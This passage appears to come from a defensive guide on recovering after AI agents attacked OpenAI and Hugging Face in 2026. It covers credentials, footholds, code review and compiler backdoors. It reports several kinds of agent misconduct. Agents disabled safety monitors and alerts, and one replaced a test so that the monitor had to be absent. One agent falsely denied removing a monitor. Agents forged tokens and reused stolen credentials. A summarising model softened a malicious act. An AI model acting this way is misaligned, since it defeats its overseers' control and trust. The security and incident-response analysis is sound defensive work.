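*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of using AI models for research in economic theory, applies the same distinction to mathematical claims. It treats every objection from the AI checker as a lead for a person to examine, because some objections are mistaken. When the checker finds no error, that shows only that its particular attempts to find one failed. If the model that proposed a proof and the model that checked it share a mistaken assumption, the checker misses the resulting error.

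The value of a clean report depends on how likely the searcher was to find and report a flaw if there was one. Let *d* be this chance and *p* the probability of a flaw before the search. Once people have dismissed any false alarms, the probability that a flaw remains after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 50%, a clean report lowers the probability to 17% when *d* is 79%, but only to 41% when *d* is 31%. If the searcher hides whatever it finds, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

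A developer can estimate *d* by planting harmless flaws in a copy of the code and counting how many the searcher reports. This works reasonably well with an honest searcher, provided the planted flaws resemble the real ones. A dishonest searcher that recognised the planted flaws could report all of them and leave out the real ones, so a perfect score would not show that its clean reports are reliable.

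Clean reports from two searchers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both searchers may miss the same flaws. If each misses 21% of flaws, together they miss about 4% when their misses are unrelated, but still 21% when they miss exactly the same ones. Two models from one family probably fall somewhere in between.

An untrusted searcher could still overwhelm reviewers with trivial problems or propose a repair that introduces a new flaw. Staff should reproduce each reported problem on an isolated copy and write the repair themselves. They should not use a live system to run any program the searcher supplies.

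### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attackers' log with leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

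Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

The work took more judgement than sorting a log, because most of the agents' actions failed and some that looked destructive changed nothing. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in "dry run" mode, which simulates an action without performing it. A searcher that overlooked this setting would have reported deletions that never happened, and staff might have spent days restoring data that was still there.

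GLM-5.2 was very probably weaker than the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so this is a real case of a weaker model helping to trace a stronger one's actions. But it was reconstructing events from a log, and analysts could check the result against the company's own records. Someone looking for a hidden flaw in code often has no separate record to check against. Hugging Face's disclosure also doesn't include an error rate for GLM-5.2, so the case is better evidence of the model's speed than of its accuracy.

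### METR, Redwood Research and GPT-5.6 Sol

The outside investigators of the July attack had far more text to read, and six days on site. Most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each transcript had only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and more than 70 working years for all of them.

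Wijk and colleagues gave most of the transcript reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They attribute about 5% of the activity to it, and they could not use the model responsible for the rest. The analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only a small part of it. Wijk and colleagues found serious errors, some only after a considerable time. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would not have been feasible in six days without AI.

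Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a misleading description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the incident did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

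The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. During the attack, the model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. The investigators also worried that reading about such cooperation could make it more inclined to protect the agents in the transcripts.

OpenAI found little evidence that the July agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, which is some reason to think deliberate deception unlikely. But the model's charitable reading of other agents is a problem for a clean-up even if it was sincere, because a searcher that finds innocent explanations for harmful actions will leave damage in place.

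The doubt affects some of the investigators' conclusions much more than others. A person can confirm that agents falsified parts of some transcripts without relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's honesty, by opening one and seeing that the output does not fit the command. But the investigators found no falsification on a larger scale, and that result depends heavily on whether the model would have noticed and reported it. A second search by another developer's model, even of a few dozen transcripts, would have strengthened that result. OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its models' private reasoning to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines.

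### What to prepare beforehand

After its experience with the commercial models, Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. For an AI developer, a model from another family would be the best choice. Staff can test it on records of past incidents and on code with planted flaws to learn what it misses and what it refuses to read. They should keep its weights and instructions where the company's own agents cannot change them, and record a hash of each. The developer also needs to reserve enough hardware for the model to read the logs within days rather than a month.

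Getting permission to process attack material takes time, and a developer can need it even for its own models. At OpenAI, safety filters also hindered the investigators until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters. It also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. Hugging Face gained access to OpenAI's programme for trusted security teams only after the attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, eight days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. A developer can apply to such programmes in advance. It can also settle with its lawyers beforehand which customer data and stolen credentials a searcher may read, and on whose computers.

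Somebody also has to judge what the searcher reports. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part in a response to a misbehaving model, and who may decide to stop work or isolate a system. The clean-up needs a similar list that names each reviewer and a substitute. Nobody on it should review changes they approved. Reviewers can save time by requiring the searcher to give the exact file and line, or log entry, behind every claim. The list also has to be long enough, because the 8,000 false alarms in the earlier calculation would occupy five engineers for 20 weeks, compared with two weeks for 50 engineers.

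## Removing footholds from infrastructure

Deleting a strange administrator account ends an intruder's access only if that account was the sole way in. During the July 2026 attack, agents collected accounts, keys and relay machines. A developer has to remove all of these, because any one left behind may be enough to recreate the rest.

### Where access survives

Accounts are the easiest footholds to find, since staff can compare the list of accounts with their records of who approved each one. Tokens are harder to find. A token is a digital pass that a server issues, often after a login, and accepts in place of a password until the token expires. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous tokens, valid for a year, from OpenAI's package server. According to OpenAI, the agents' later attempts to gain administrator rights failed. An administrator's token with the same lifetime would still work after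 most investigations had ended.

Programs can also restore access. A scheduled job, which starts a program at set times, could recreate a deleted account every night. A plug-in can do the same whenever its host program runs. According to noze, agents at Hugging Face spread self-restarting programs across 11 machines. Stopping such a program achieves little unless whatever restarts it is also removed.

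Some footholds are changes to the network. On 19 July, agents created load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. These services accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines, so they could have exposed part of the research infrastructure to anyone outside. At Hugging Face, agents used a stolen key to add the container at Modal to Hugging Face's private network, so a machine the company did not own could reach systems closed to the public.

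Other footholds lie outside the developer's systems, such as the external storage account where agents had been keeping stolen material. Wiping every machine OpenAI owned would not have affected that account.

Each foothold has an obvious fix that can leave the access in place.

| Foothold | Incomplete fix | Why access can survive it | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Change its password | Tokens from earlier logins may still work | Delete the account and cancel its tokens |
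| Token | Wait for it to expire | Expiry may be a year away | Revoke it, or replace the key that signed it |
| Signing key | Revoke the tokens made with it | The holder can make more | Replace it and have every server reject the old one |
| Scheduled job or plug-in | Stop the program | The program starts again | Rebuild the machine without it |
| Network route | Block one address | Traffic can take another route | Deny all traffic by default and remove unknown devices |
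| Outside storage | Delete the files | Someone may have copied them | Replace every credential found there |

### Why a stolen signing key matters most

When a server issues a token, it writes the account's name, its rights and an expiry time. It uses a secret number, the signing key, to compute a digital signature from that text. Other servers check that the signature matches the text, and many check nothing else. Changing one character of the text makes the signature invalid, but someone who holds the key can write a new text that grants administrator rights until next year and sign it correctly.

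Staff revoke a token by adding it to a list of tokens that servers must refuse. They can't list a token that nobody has made yet, so even after they revoke a hundred forged tokens, anyone who holds the signing key can make another. Deleting accounts may not help either, because a server that trusts the token's signature may never look up the account.

Short lifetimes normally limit the harm from a stolen token, but they don't protect against a stolen signing key, because whoever holds the key can keep issuing new tokens. Agents at Hugging Face found a signing key among the secrets of a cluster (a group of machines that software manages as one) and from then on issued their own short-lived tokens. On 12 July, an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account.

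Replacing the key solves the problem once every server rejects the old one. Many systems accept both keys for a while so that people who logged in before the change can keep working. After a theft, that overlap also gives the intruder more time, so it is usually better to end it at once and have everyone log in again.

Investigators can look for forged tokens by comparing the tokens that accounts used with the servers' record of the tokens they issued. A token that was used but not recorded as issued is probably a forgery. This works only if the record is complete and the intruder could not write to it.

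A master key can unlock stored copies of other keys, including the signing key. The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included the package server's master key. If a developer replaced only the signing key after such a theft, whoever had the master key might be able to unlock the new signing key as soon as the server saved it.

### The key that one model left for another

On the morning of 13 July, agents took control of OpenAI's package server through a previously unknown flaw. They copied its signing key and forged an administrator's token, which the server accepted. Half an hour later they were using the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions. They also sent the key to a site outside OpenAI.

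The agents left behind the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and a program for making tokens. All three were in a part of the server's cache that anyone on the research network could read without logging in. Six days later, agents in a separate test run found them, decrypted the key, and made a new administrator's token, which the server also accepted.

These later agents ran a different model, which OpenAI describes as a member of the same family as its Astra model but with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The case isn't a direct test of an emergency downgrade, because OpenAI had not yet withdrawn the model behind most of the earlier attack, but the later agents needed only the files.

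OpenAI points out that agents able to create new administrator credentials did not need to keep a program running on the server. A scan for malicious programs could therefore have found nothing while anyone with the key could still get into the server. Deleting the files from the cache would not have been enough either, because a copy had already left the company.

The leftover files probably also lowered how capable an intruder had to be. The first agents had to find and exploit an unknown flaw, while later agents only had to recognise what the files were for and use an existing program. A fallback model that could never have carried out the original break-in might still manage that, so a downgrade offers less protection while such files remain.

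There is some evidence that models will use credentials other agents have left behind. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took a Hugging Face credential from the agents' message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The agent was working on a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and a fallback model doing ordinary programming would have less reason to try this. Still, a developer should keep its fallback agents away from caches, message boards and old storage until staff have removed any credentials there, or at least made them useless.

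### What the two companies removed and rebuilt

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods (groups of one or more containers that a cluster runs together) that models had created. They also disabled 311 package repositories that agents had been using to exchange messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and blocked two of the methods that agents had used to gain higher privileges.

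Disabling the repositories rather than deleting them immediately was sensible, because staff have to read the messages in them to learn which stolen credentials to replace and which outside companies to warn.

Staff should not rely only on the reconstructed sequence of events to find the accounts they need to delete. OpenAI's published chronology gives creation dates for three administrator accounts, two on 26 June and one on 19 July, so it leaves out at least 19 of the 22 accounts. The chronology covers only key events, so the omission doesn't suggest concealment. But an engineer who deleted only the accounts it mentions would leave most of the 22 working. It is safer to compare every existing account with a record of approvals.

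OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised. It then began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, the cloud service that managed its containers, the database and the storage. OpenAI does not explain why it went beyond the footholds it had found. It probably did so because agents had held administrator rights over the cluster and could have changed almost anything on it, so OpenAI could not be sure it had found every change.

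OpenAI first blocked research containers from reaching the package server and later removed the server from the research environment altogether. Removing a service is sometimes better than cleaning it, especially if intruders have broken into it repeatedly and the company can get software packages another way.

OpenAI does not say how many credentials it replaced, which is a significant gap given that agents read 956 secrets. Its published numbers cover things that models created, whereas a stolen credential looks the same as it did before the theft.

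Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules for what could run on its clusters and advised users to replace their access tokens.

Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, gives a much larger figure for the rebuilding. He says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. According to Lee, scattered code from the agents' hacking test looked the same as real rootkits, programs that give an intruder deep, hidden control of a machine. With clean images, staff did not have to establish whether a suspicious file was a harmless test exercise, which could have taken days.

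Lee's figure of "a third" is plausible, but it is second-hand and too vague to use as a benchmark. He was well placed to know, because he co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, and the post-mortem draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders. But he attributes the figure to Hugging Face, whose disclosure of 16 July mentions only the compromised machines and gives no fraction. The alliance's public summary of the post-mortem doesn't give one either. It is also unclear whether "a third" refers to machines, clusters or services.

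Hugging Face did not have to rebuild everything. According to noze, the company found that agents had read an internal database but never written to it, and its network records ruled out the bulk removal of data. Its published packages and container images still matched their recorded hashes. Records like these let a company leave a system in place based on evidence, rather than because nobody has noticed a problem.

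### The order of work

Staff should cut the network routes first. If they issue new passwords while an intruder can still read the password store, the intruder gets those too. At Hugging Face, the agents' last recorded action came after the security team had cut their network access.

Blocking all connections and then allowing the few that the clean-up needs is safer than blocking only addresses known to be malicious. A list of malicious addresses would not have stopped those agents, because they passed instructions through public services, including more than a hundred single-use addresses and datasets on Hugging Face's own platform. Ordinary filters let traffic to such sites through because the sites have good reputations. OpenAI at first blocked all outbound traffic from its research containers. It also deleted private links to the service they had used to read the web and prevented anyone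 from creating new load balancers open to the internet.

The next step is to replace credentials, starting with those that can create or unlock others. Staff replace master keys and signing keys first, then the credentials for administrators' accounts, then those that programs use, and finally ordinary logins. The reverse order wastes effort. If a company replaces 3,000 ordinary passwords on Monday but doesn't replace the signing key until Friday, someone with the old key can use it until then to issue administrator's tokens and collect the new passwords.

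Staff need clean machines to make new keys, but they also need keys to set up clean machines. They can start with a few newly installed computers that have never been connected to the affected network, and use these to create new administrator accounts and the top-level keys. They then give each remaining service its new credentials only after rebuilding the machine it runs on, because whoever controls a compromised machine can steal any new key sent to it.

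Replacing a credential is also the time to check what access it gives. One stolen credential gave agents administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's clusters, because someone had mistakenly put its account in the most powerful user group. If the account had stayed in that group, anyone who stole the replacement credential would have had the same rights.

Staff can then rebuild machines from known-good copies, but they have to close the original way in before reconnecting anything. In early July OpenAI rebuilt its package server and revoked the agents' credentials, but by 8 July agents had used another flaw to get back on the internet.

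An AI developer needs to choose the copy with particular care. Many companies describe their machines and networks in code, which automated tools use to build them. If the suspect model wrote some of that code, a rebuilt cluster may contain the same open route or extra account as the old one. OpenAI lists access to this kind of code among the permissions that agents tested on 19 July, though it does not report that they changed any. A company should rebuild from code that predates the suspect period, or have people read every later change before rebuilding. If 2,000 of the invented laboratory's 40,000 code changes concern infrastructure, its 50 engineers could read them in two and a half days.

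Staff restore the data next, without any programs. Database backups may include scripts that run when someone opens a record, and file store backups may include plug-ins. Staff can copy the records into a newly installed database and leave the scripts behind. They also have to check what the records do, because restoring a table of users also restores any administrator account the suspect model added.

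The signing key that agents reused on 19 July was in a cache, which many people would consider harmless data. Staff can usually delete caches, since the server can fetch their contents again from the original source. Some datasets are dangerous to load. The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a dataset that made the company's processing machines run the agents' code, so the flaw in the processing software had to be fixed before anyone could safely reload such files.

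The last step is to watch for attempts to use old credentials. A server can reject a replaced password or token and still raise an alarm. Each alarm is worth investigating promptly, because nobody has a good reason to use a credential after it has been replaced. Many alarms will come from legitimate programs that staff forgot to update, but the others may reveal a foothold that the search missed.

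Staff can add false credentials that no legitimate program uses. Lee recommends planting them widely, along with fake accounts and servers, because agents cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. He says the agents' early exploration of Hugging Face produced many signals that were each too weak to trigger a response. A single use of a false credential is much clearer evidence. Monitoring should last at least as long as the longest-lived credential that might not have been replaced, which could mean a year.

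### Selective cleaning and full rebuilding

Selective cleaning means removing the footholds investigators have found and leaving everything else in place. It keeps services running, preserves legitimate work, and avoids the mistakes people make when they rebuild complicated systems in a hurry. But it depends on investigators having found every foothold.

Fully rebuilding a machine requires knowing much less about what the intruder did than cleaning it selectively. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than reconstructing steps that an AI may have invented. Agents' notes and logs can describe break-ins that never happened. If staff clean selectively, they have to determine whether each claim is true, and they may spend a day looking for an account that an agent never created. Rebuilding the machine lets staff leave most of those claims unresolved.

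The main evidence for this advice is a single incident. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists immutable infrastructure and the mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. With immutable infrastructure, staff replace a running machine with a fresh copy of a stored image and never repair it. Hugging Face used several measures at once, so readers can't tell from its recovery how much each contributed. The alliance published the post-mortem only two weeks after the intrusion ended, which is too soon to rule out a foothold designed to stay dormant for months.

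The argument for rebuilding a machine is strongest where the suspect model had administrator rights, because it could have changed the tools that staff would use to inspect the machine. A clean result from those tools would then be weak evidence that the machine is clean. If records kept outside the machine confirm that the model could only read files, there may be nothing to rebuild, though staff would still need to replace any credentials in the files it read.

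Machines on which the model had limited rights to make changes fall in between. For these, the choice between selective cleaning and a full rebuild can depend on how much damage a missed foothold would cause. Let *m* be the chance that selective cleaning misses a foothold that someone later uses, *L* the resulting damage, and *C* the extra work of a full rebuild, with *L* and *C* in the same unit, such as hours of work. If a rebuild would remove every foothold, it is worth doing when *m* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose rebuilding a small cluster takes 500 hours more than cleaning it, and the use of a missed foothold would cause 5,000 hours of further work. Rebuilding is then worth doing if *m* is above 10%.

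Rebuilding and selective cleaning also need different preparation. A company needs protected images and practice in using them to rebuild quickly, and the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to test the rebuild process before an incident. Selective cleaning requires detailed logs from outside the affected machines. A company that has prepared for neither may have to rebuild its systems by hand.

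### The laboratory's 5,000 credentials

The laboratory and the times in this example are invented. The suspect model could reach 5,000 of the laboratory's credentials. Suppose the logs contain signs that it copied 40 of them. Replacing those 40 by hand, at two hours each, would take 80 hours. Replacing all 5,000 would take far longer, even if scripts did much of the work.

| Order | Credentials | Number | Average work on each | Total work |
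|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Master keys and signing keys | 10 | 20 hours | 200 hours |
| 2 | Administrators' credentials | 190 | 2 hours | 380 hours |
| 3 | Credentials that programs use | 1,800 | 20 minutes | 600 hours |
| 4 | Ordinary logins of staff and agents | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 100 hours |

The total is 1,280 hours, or just over three working days for 50 engineers. The cleanup would take longer in practice, because only a few people can work on the signing keys and the others must wait for them.

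Revoking only the 40 listed credentials is enough only if the list is complete, and Hugging Face's experience suggests it would not be. A plain search of its logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as analysts recovered after working out the agents' encryption. If the laboratory's search also found only a quarter, the model copied 160 credentials and 120 of them would still work.

Even an excellent search might miss a stolen credential. If the laboratory had a 99% chance of identifying each of the 160 copied credentials, independently of the others, there would be about an 80% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰) that at least one remained in use.

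Full replacement takes 1,200 hours more than replacing the 40 credentials. If a surviving credential led to a second clean-up taking 5,000 hours, full replacement would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that was above 24%. Someone would first have to find and use the credential, and perhaps nobody would with the suspect model locked away. If only one surviving credential in ten were ever used, a 99% search followed by selective replacement would probably be less work. With 120 survivors, the same rate would make a second clean-up almost certain. The laboratory should replace all 5,000 credentials, because it does not know which situation it is in and a thief who reached its model weights could do far more than 5,000 hours' worth of harm.

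Engineers can still use the list of 40 to set priorities within each row of the table, starting with the credentials that the model is known to have copied. If an intruder is using one of them, engineers should disable it immediately, whatever its row, and issue a replacement when its turn comes.

Some credentials can be retired instead of replaced because nobody needs them any more. If no team claims a program's credential, engineers can disable it and see whether anything stops working. If they can retire 400 of the 1,800 this way, at five minutes each, they save 100 hours compared with replacing them and leave fewer credentials for a later intruder to steal.

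The laboratory cannot replace credentials that belong to other people. Agents at OpenAI posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on their message board, and only those users or Hugging Face could cancel them. The laboratory should warn the owners of such credentials as soon as it finds them, even if its own rebuilding is unfinished. It should not test whether they still work, because logging in with one would be another unauthorised entry.

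## Finding and removing backdoors in code

The laboratory can replace every credential, because a new password works as well as the old one. It has no ready replacements for the 40,000 code changes, so staff have to decide what to do with each one, usually without a person reading it.

### Revert, rewrite, review or accept

Engineers can revert a suspect change by restoring the earlier lines, or rewrite it by having someone who has not read the suspect version write new code for the same purpose. They can also review the change and keep it if they find nothing wrong, or accept it unread.

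Reverting a change removes any flaw in it, even one nobody has noticed. This works well for recent changes that nothing else depends on, but it gets much harder once other code relies on the change. Suppose the suspect model altered a shared function early on to return times in seconds instead of milliseconds, and 60 later changes use the new version. If engineers reverted only the function, the times in all 60 would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. They would have to correct each one, along with any code that depends on it. Stored data causes a similar problem, because records saved in a new format stay in that format after engineers restore the old code.

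Reverting can also bring back old bugs. Linux developers faced this problem in April 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota sent them deliberately flawed patches under false names to see whether reviewers would notice. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), proposed reverting 190 of the university's earlier patches at once. Another 68 needed checking by hand, in some cases because later patches had already corrected or removed them. Many of the 190 turned out to fix real bugs, so volunteers reread the university's work patch by patch.

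The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published the results about two weeks later. Of 435 patches, 349 were correct, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and later patches had already fixed another 25. Most of the remaining 22 were obsolete or older than the research group. The board also found that reviewers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches sent under false names.

The 39 faulty patches appear to have been honest mistakes. They make up 9% of the total. If the same share of 3,000 changes at the laboratory were faulty, its engineers would find about 270 flaws, perhaps three or four of them deliberate. The rate for an AI model's code could be quite different, but honest mistakes would probably still far outnumber sabotage.

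A deliberate flaw can look the same as an accidental one. Suppose a service has five entry points, but only four check whether a user's access has expired. A programmer could easily have forgotten the fifth check, or a model could have left it out on purpose so that it could get back in later. Engineers can fix the flaw without knowing which happened, but they need to judge whether it was deliberate to decide how much further to look. If the flaw is serious and the code is sensitive, it is safer to assume the model introduced it deliberately. Engineers would then read the other changes from the same agent run and look for the same omission elsewhere.

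Rewriting is slow, so it makes most sense for short pieces of critical code, such as the part of a login program that compares passwords. Someone who starts from a description of what the program should do is less likely to repeat an error than a reviewer who starts from the suspect code and may follow its reasoning. Engineers can reasonably accept code unread when it can do little harm. Agents also write many single-use scripts, which engineers can delete.

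### Which changes to read first

Reading all 40,000 changes at 30 minutes each would take 20,000 hours, so the laboratory starts with the code where a flaw would do the most damage or make other damage harder to find. The change counts below are invented.

| Order | Kind of code | Changes | Reading time | Why it comes early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access: logins, permissions, handling of keys | 800 | 400 hours | A flaw can let an intruder back in after staff have replaced every credential |
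| 2 | Builds: compilers, build scripts, lists of outside packages, machine set-up | 1,200 | 600 hours | A flaw can spread to every program the company builds |
| 3 | Monitoring: monitors, alerts, logs and the tests that protect them | 300 | 150 hours | A flaw can hide further damage |
| 4 | Training: data filters, scoring programs, training code | 700 | 350 hours | A flaw can affect a successor model |

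Reading these 3,000 changes takes 1,500 hours, or just under four working days for 50 engineers. The access and build changes among them are the laboratory's 2,000 infrastructure changes. If staff already read those before rebuilding their machines, two-thirds of the work is done.

The other 37,000 changes stay unread. If the four harmful changes fell at random among the 40,000, the sensitive group would have only a 27% chance of containing any of them. But a model acting to gain lasting access or influence would have reason to target sensitive code. If each harmful change had an 80% chance of being there, the group would almost certainly contain at least one, though the chance of it containing all four would be only 41%. Finding one would give engineers a pattern to search for in the other changes.

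The fallback model can screen the remaining 37,000 changes. If it wrongly flagged 20% of honest changes, the same false-alarm rate as models using a list of error types had in the experiment on written reasoning, people would have about 7,400 changes to check. Checking them would take 3,700 hours and bring the total to 5,200 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to read everything.

Engineers should sort the changes by what the code can do when it runs, because the suspect model chose the file names and wrote the descriptions, which may be misleading. A change labelled "formatting" belongs in the group reviewed first if the program it alters runs with administrator rights. Within each group, engineers can start with changes that no person approved and changes that altered both the code and its test.

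The search also has to include changes that nobody accepted. On 13 July, Hugging Face's automated tests ran code that OpenAI's agents had proposed for one of its private repositories, and the code sent a signal over the network. According to OpenAI, the change never reached the main code or a release. A search limited to merged changes would miss this code, even though it ran on a testing machine.

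### Agents that switched off monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work, not attacking anything, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

In the case of 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from staff feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything in Slack while it searched. When the monitor for this work stalled, the agent first decided that the ban did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent handling part of the job agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts turned off. The subagent emptied the lists of people who receive alerts and allowed results to be saved only if alerts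 were suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In CNA's second case, three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while copying code from another project. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the GPT-6 Astra agent passed the job to a subagent, it loosened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the copied code, and both agents took this as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced the automatic test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

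The Astra agent reported the work as finished without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked directly, it replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI calls this answer false, although the word "enabled" might suggest a narrower claim.

A change like this outlasts the model. If OpenAI had withdrawn Astra the next day, the copied program would still have run without a monitor, whichever model it used. The replaced test also makes the repair harder. An engineer who put the monitor back would see a test fail and might conclude that the monitor was the mistake. A fallback agent told to keep all tests passing might remove the monitor again. Engineers should therefore restore the tests from a known-good copy before they restore the code.

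In the Sol case, staff can go back and read what the monitor recorded while the alerts were off. Anything that ran without a monitor in the Astra case has no such record, so staff would have to look for other evidence. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false, but that rule offers no protection when nobody receives the alert.

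Help Net Security also reports several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off, though the agent itself was still monitored. Reading code changes might not reveal this if the agent chose the setting at launch. Staff can find such work by comparing everything that is running with the list of programs that send data to the monitors.

Neither of the two main cases received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately. No automatic control stopped either run. OpenAI has since told its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a written argument that monitoring is adequate, called a safety case, for each category of work, and to shut down work that doesn't meet this requirement.

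OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or the models may tend to evade it. The company plans to test these explanations by running paired evaluations, rerunning agents from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity.

The answer would affect where to search. If the agents misread their instructions, similar changes are most likely in jobs with similar instructions, such as copying a reference program exactly. If the models tend to evade monitoring, such changes could be anywhere a monitor hindered an agent. Until OpenAI knows which explanation is right, a developer in its position has good reason to check every change to monitoring from the suspect period. Checking the 300 monitoring changes in the laboratory's table would take each engineer three hours.

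### A backdoor that is missing from the source code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the instructions that the computer runs. People review the source code and assume that the executable does the same thing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described how a corrupted compiler can make that assumption false.

Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so each version compiles the next. This lets a compiler pass on information that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson's harmless example is a symbol for the vertical tab, a character with the code number 11. A programmer first writes the number into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol, because the existing executable already translates the symbol to 11 and will produce a new executable that does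 the same.

A backdoor can spread in the same way. Thompson changed a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the login program and added a secret password to the executable. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Every compiler built with the corrupted one would then also be corrupted, and reading source code would not reveal the backdoor.

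*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The demonstration also corrupted the disassembler, which programmers could have used to inspect the executable.

The risk of an AI model corrupting a compiler in this way is still theoretical. But a suspect model that could replace a compiler for even one day might leave a backdoor that survives a perfect review of all 40,000 changes. For a compiler from an outside supplier, the simplest remedy is to download it again from that supplier and compare hashes. The staff should not use the copy in the company's own cache, because the model may have been able to alter it.

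### Checking a compiler with another compiler

If the company builds or changes a compiler, it can test it with diverse double-compiling. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof of the method. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler has an executable *A* and source code *s*, and *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling *s* with *A*. The test also needs a different compiler, *T*, that the tester has reason to trust.

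1. The tester compiles *s* with *T*, which gives an executable *X*.
2. The tester uses *X* to compile *s* again, which gives an executable *Y*.
3. The tester compares *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

*X* will normally differ from *A*, because two compilers rarely turn the same source into the same instructions. But if *A* contains nothing hidden, *X* and *A* should behave identically, since both implement *s*. They should therefore produce identical output when they compile *s*, so *Y* should match *A* exactly. If *A* contains a hidden addition that *T* did not also insert into *X*, *Y* will lack it and will not match *A*.

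The proof holds only if *T* has no hidden feature that affects this test and handles the language as *s* requires. The compiler that *s* describes must also always give the same output for the same input, and the comparison must run on a machine the intruder could not influence.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a small one corrupted on purpose and GCC, a large, widely used compiler. The GCC comparison failed at first because the build process had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. Finding this cause took a long time, but after Wheeler corrected the build process, the results matched exactly. A failed comparison is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that anyone tampered with the compiler.

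A match shows only that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source code. If the suspect model put a backdoor in the source, both executables will contain it and the test will pass, so someone still has to read the source.

Reading only the oldest and newest versions of the source isn't enough either. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker adds malicious code to one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. When the corrupted compiler compiles the clean source of the next version, it inserts the backdoor into the new executable. An engineer who compared the source from before the suspect period with today's source would find no difference that explained the backdoor.

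Wheeler prefers a completely different compiler for *T*, because an older version of the same one may share its corruption. But a developer cleaning up after one model can use an older version if they have a protected executable from before the suspect period, which cannot contain anything that model added. Engineers can use it to build today's compiler from source they have reviewed, without running any compiler from the suspect period. This would not remove a backdoor that somebody else had planted earlier.

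### Rebuilding programs to compare them

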